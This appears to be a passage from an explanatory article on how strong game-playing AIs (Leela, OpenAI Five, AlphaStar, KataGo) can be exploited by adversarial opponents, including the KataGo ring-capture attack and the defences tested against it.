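Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply as well as the program itself could. With enough search, the program starts to play like the strongest engines in normal chess, whose style does worse in odds games. Joshi's method, search-contempt, stops refining the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position. It then samples those replies in fixed proportions, including mistakes, while it keeps improving the program's own moves. The program therefore approximates a best response to a fallible player. Some of the resulting moves are objectively bad, and a better opponent could punish them.

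Leela can also lose points because it is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. This means it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw in games that Leela might well have gone on to win.

### Thousands of opponents

OpenAI Five was a set of policies for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Five days after it beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days to find out whether creative or unusual play could exploit it. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

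The win count includes 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those, OpenAI Five still won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%). The games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 playable characters.

This is strong evidence of breadth but weaker evidence about exploitability. A team that found a guaranteed way to win and used it in ten games would have lowered the overall win rate by only 0.14 percentage points.

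DeepMind's AlphaStar, also from 2019, played the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that its rating was above those of 99.8% of ranked human players. This figure is a position in a ranking, so it isn't directly comparable to OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate. The final version played 30 rated games with each of the game's three races under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play.

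### How a league widens the set of beaten opponents

Programs like these learn largely by self-play, in which a policy practises against copies of itself. The policy can end up cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock learns to play paper to beat itself, then scissors, then rock again. Practising against all earlier versions equally often prevents this in theory, but the policy learns little from most of those games because it already wins them.

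AlphaStar's training chose opponents in proportion to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the current agent's win rate against the opponent and p is a positive number that sets how strongly training favours difficult opponents. Suppose the league contains 900 past players. The agent beats 899 of them 95% of the time, but beats the last one, which has found a weakness, only 10% of the time. With equal chances, that player would appear in about 0.1% of games, and the agent could ignore it at almost no cost to its average. With p = 2, it appears in 26%.

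The league also contained agents trained to find weaknesses. "Main exploiters" trained against the main agents, and "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general. Once it had beaten its targets in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, a frozen copy joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat it. Main exploiters then started again from a network that imitated human players.

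Human games mattered because some strategies are very hard to discover by trial and error. A policy that fights well with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, so training discourages aircraft before the policy learns to use them well. Starting from 971,000 recorded human games gave the league access to such strategies.

During training, main exploiters became less successful against the main agents, and the main agents did better against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies. Both results suggest that the main agents could beat a growing range of opponents. But the results don't show what weaknesses an attacker could find with more training time and a fixed target.

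### The ring that KataGo doesn't see

Wang and colleagues gave their adversaries both of these advantages. They trained them against fixed copies of KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was far stronger than any human. Each adversary could only make legal moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against weak early versions and moved on to stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves, so its training did not push it to imitate KataGo.

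The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network running without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, a few stray enemy stones in a large area were enough to cancel KataGo's points for that area.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained another adversary, using 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found a different weakness.

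In Go, a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

The attack worked with or without the passing rule. These are the results without it. A visit is one pass of KataGo's search through possible continuations:

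| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The last row has a 95% interval of 58% to 84%, so search reduces the weakness but is far from removing it.

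If the players draw lots for colours, Go is a symmetric game with a value of 0. An adversary that wins 97.3% of such games has an average score of 0.95, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can use the method too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs the same way.

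Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs, so the weakness is not limited to one network.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary's win rate against the new networks dropped steadily, and in one test with only 32 visits it won none of 50 games. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

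Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make it hard to follow a long ring, while a vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly.

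New adversaries beat all of them:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
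| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computation an attack needed, and the separately trained adversary almost always lost once the defender searched more. Each defended version also learned to beat the particular adversary it had practised against, but its skill didn't carry over to rings of a slightly different shape, even though people find them all about equally easy to handle. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat.

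The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. If neither copy of a program knows how to attack a ring, it never loses a game by misjudging one, and training doesn't correct the error. Training an agent on levels where the coin is always at the end leaves the same kind of gap. The researchers suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, using methods that maintain many different players, or letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack.

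Joshi suggests that search-contempt could also help, because it steers self-play towards positions that the network misjudges. From a quick look through the games, he estimates that it makes interesting positions 20 to 30 times as frequent. This would protect a Go program only if those positions included vulnerable rings. Training a new adversary against the resulting program would test whether it is protected.

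### A misjudged position or a different goal

KataGo may have lost because it plays to win but misjudges rings of stones. Or it may play for something that coincided with winning only in self-play, which would be goal misgeneralization. An obvious candidate is a position that its network rates as won, and KataGo reached many of these positions in games it lost.

But any player who acts on a mistaken judgement does the same, so a useful test is whether the behaviour changes when the player has better information. More search lets KataGo look further ahead using the actual rules, and Wang and colleagues found that it then evaluated decisive positions more accurately and lost less often. This favours the explanation that KataGo had misjudged those positions. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, ran past a coin that was in plain view.

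The passing trick is more ambiguous. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were lost and remove them, and by that count KataGo was ahead when it passed. It might have learned to pursue that kind of lead instead of a win under its own rules. But when KataGo searched with only eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 99.9% to 15%, which suggests that a little search was often enough for KataGo to detect that passing would lose. An adversary that simulated those eight visits exactly still won 88% of games.

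For the network without search, the two explanations can predict exactly the same moves, so only its internal activations could distinguish them. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one in which a single changed stone broke it, and found that the activations differed strongly in a few channels of one layer. Training on ring positions altered those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The training seems to have changed how the network recognizes rings, which again points to a misjudgement rather than a different goal.
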